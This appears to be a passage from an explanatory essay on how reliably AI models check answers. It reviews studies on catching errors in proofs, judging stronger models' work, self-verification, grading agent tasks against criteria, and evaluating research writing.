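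Errors in research papers are harder to find. In Barkallah and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 mini found about 90% of the wrong steps in *Hard2Verify* over eight runs, but only about 60% of the known errors in 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error. It also raised several objections per paper that matched none of the known errors, though some of these may have been real errors that the authors never mentioned.

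Researchers caught more errors in proofs by having a model rewrite each proof as separate pieces, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument, and then check the pieces one at a time. One faulty proof had shown that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later step assumed that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. This doesn't follow, because the set could contain 1 and −2. The mistake is easier to see when the two statements are side by side than when they are pages apart. Expert referees had reported errors in 16 AI-written proofs of research problems. GPT-5.5 found 66% of those errors with this method and 54% when it read each proof whole.

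### Judging a stronger model

A verifier's error rates also depend on which model wrote the answer. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 14 open models and GPT-4o answer more than 4,000 mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning questions with known answers, then judge one another's answers.

The strength of the model that wrote an answer mainly affected whether verifiers could catch wrong answers. On the mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from the weak Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradicted themselves or made obvious slips. Strong models tended to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it, so their wrong answers looked sound.

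For example, suppose that a weaker model is right 40% of the time and a stronger one 70%, and that Qwen2.5-72B, as the verifier, accepts 95% of the right answers from both. If people keep only the answers it accepts, the share that is right rises from 40% to 66% for the weaker model, but only from 70% to 73% for the stronger one. Checking therefore adds least to the stronger model's answers, which are the ones people most need help judging. However, a weak model with a good verifier can nearly match a stronger model. On one group of mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 percentage points behind Gemma2-27B, but only 2.5 points behind once GPT-4o had filtered both models' answers.

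Problem difficulty mainly affected whether verifiers accepted right answers, which they did less often on harder problems. Zhou and colleagues found a likely reason, which is that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare the results. On the hardest problems, 39.1% of wrongful rejections involved a mistake in the verifier's own solution. A verifier that works this way is redoing the task and loses much of the advantage that checking is supposed to have.

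On problems of medium difficulty, verifiers' accuracy at judging answers rose almost linearly with their ability to solve problems. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65%, however good the verifier was at solving. The researchers defined difficulty by how often these 15 models succeeded, and models have improved a lot since. Current models would probably level off on harder problems than these, but the experiment can't show how hard.

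A weaker model may be able to tell which of two answers is better. Davidson and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which models preferred stronger models' outputs to their own, although they couldn't match their quality. This supports the claim that models can pick a good answer from several, but gives much less support to the claim that they can certify an answer as correct. A model could prefer an answer because it is fuller or better organised without being able to tell whether it is right. When the stronger model is wrong, a weaker judge is most likely to pass the mistakes that are well organised.

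### Judging its own answers

In *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 93% of its own correct steps but 85% of GPT-5's. It also caught a smaller share of its own errors than of the other two models' errors. Gemini's errors may be harder to catch, since GPT-5 also had the most trouble with them. A model may also find it easier to follow arguments that resemble its own, so these results may not show favouritism.

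*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) compared 37 models and found that checking by the same model, or by one from the same family, improved results only a little. It attributes this to false acceptances, since a model that made a mistake is likely to judge it correct when checking.

Asking a model to check its own answer several times may not help find errors. *TCS-BENCH* (2026) tested models on 300 proofs from recent research in theoretical computer science. When Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted its own proof, its repeated verdicts were unanimous 93.4% of the time, so they rarely helped identify which accepted proofs were wrong. Critiques by a different model were much more informative. With them, a randomly chosen correct proof got a better verdict than a randomly chosen wrong one between 85% and 90% of the time.

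Two systems built on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 54% and 55% of the tasks. When one model critiqued the other's proof and its verdicts decided which of the two proofs to submit, the combination solved between 68% and 71%. This is better evidence of useful checking ability than a comparison of scores, because the checking increased the number of correct proofs submitted.

Training can also turn checking ability into solving ability. In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three small models answer mathematics questions in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and trained them using the last answer as a guide. Accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, and the gap between checking and producing shrank by 26% to 40%. A large gap may therefore be temporary, since training on a model's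 own judgements tends to narrow it.

### Work without an answer key

All these experiments need someone who knows the right answer, at least to score the judge. Chandak and colleagues measured how much it helps to give the judge that answer. DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, judged another model's answers to mathematics questions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, its grades matched the correct ones at 0.72 without the reference answers and 0.98 with them. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97 when it had the answers. Having the reference answers mattered far more than the size of the judge, but open-ended work has no answer key.

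Even on questions with definite answers, success in mathematics carries over unevenly to other subjects. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), GPT-5.5 answered 513 very hard questions from the test Humanity's Last Exam, and Gemini 3.1 Pro questioned it about its answers. The method then marked some answers as reliable.

| Field | Questions | Correct among answers marked reliable | Correct among the rest |
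|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 89 | 76.7% | 27.6% |
| Chemistry | 26 | 77.8% | 29.4% |
| Computer science and AI | 66 | 68.6% | 32.3% |
| Humanities and social science | 79 | 61.9% | 37.8% |
| Biology and medicine | 147 | 50.0% | 32.9% |
| Physics | 37 | 33.3% | 18.8% |
| Engineering | 25 | 31.2% | 55.6% |

The check separated good answers from bad ones well in mathematics. In biology and medicine, the largest group, half of the answers it marked reliable were wrong. In engineering, the answers it marked reliable were worse than the rest, but chance could explain this because the engineering group had only ten correct answers in all.

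#### Long tasks done by AI agents

AI judges can do very well on long tasks when someone has written down exactly what to check. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) compared ways of grading the work of AI agents against 2,586 criteria. With the best method, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly marked 21 criteria as met and 44 as unmet. With another method, it wrongly marked 111 as met and 1,093 as unmet, but it also read only about a thirtieth as much material, which probably explains much of the difference. GPT-5.6 Luna made 131 errors with the best method and cost $7.80, compared with 65 errors and $298 for Sol.

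These results show that a model can apply criteria accurately if it looks at enough evidence. Models are worse at writing the criteria than at applying them. *VerifierBench* (2026) asked 19 models to write programs that check whether an AI agent has completed a task. The best, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.1 on a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the correct verdicts. The programs rejected 79% to 96% of bad solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of good ones. For coding tasks, they accepted 40% of good solutions on average.

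Most models make the opposite mistake when checking proofs and accept too many flawed ones. The difference makes sense if the models write checks for one particular solution and then reject others that work equally well, as programmers' own tests often do.

#### Research ideas and writing

People don't all accept the same criteria for judging a research idea or an essay, so researchers usually score an AI judge by how often it agrees with experts. Agreement is a poor measure when the experts disagree. Suppose two experts label ideas good or bad, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 68% of ideas, because they are both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. A perfect AI judge would agree with either expert on only 80%. If the experts share a bias, perhaps towards fashionable subjects, a judge that copies their bias could agree with them more often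 than a perfect one would.

The closest evidence from research itself comes from two AI-written papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. The AI reviewer that was a copy of the author model did not simply favour its own work, but both papers were bad, so the study can't show whether AI reviewers would recognise a good one. The advantage models sometimes have in checking mathematics has therefore not been established for research ideas or writing.

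Benchmarks also underrepresent hard-to-grade work, as *benchmarking real work* points out about software. The essay suggests that engineers save a copy of their code and a rough description of the task before they start a real job. Afterward, an AI system turns the description into a full specification with conditions for a judge, and the engineer checks whether the judge's verdicts are right. This takes much less effort than grading an unfamiliar task, because the engineer has just done the work.
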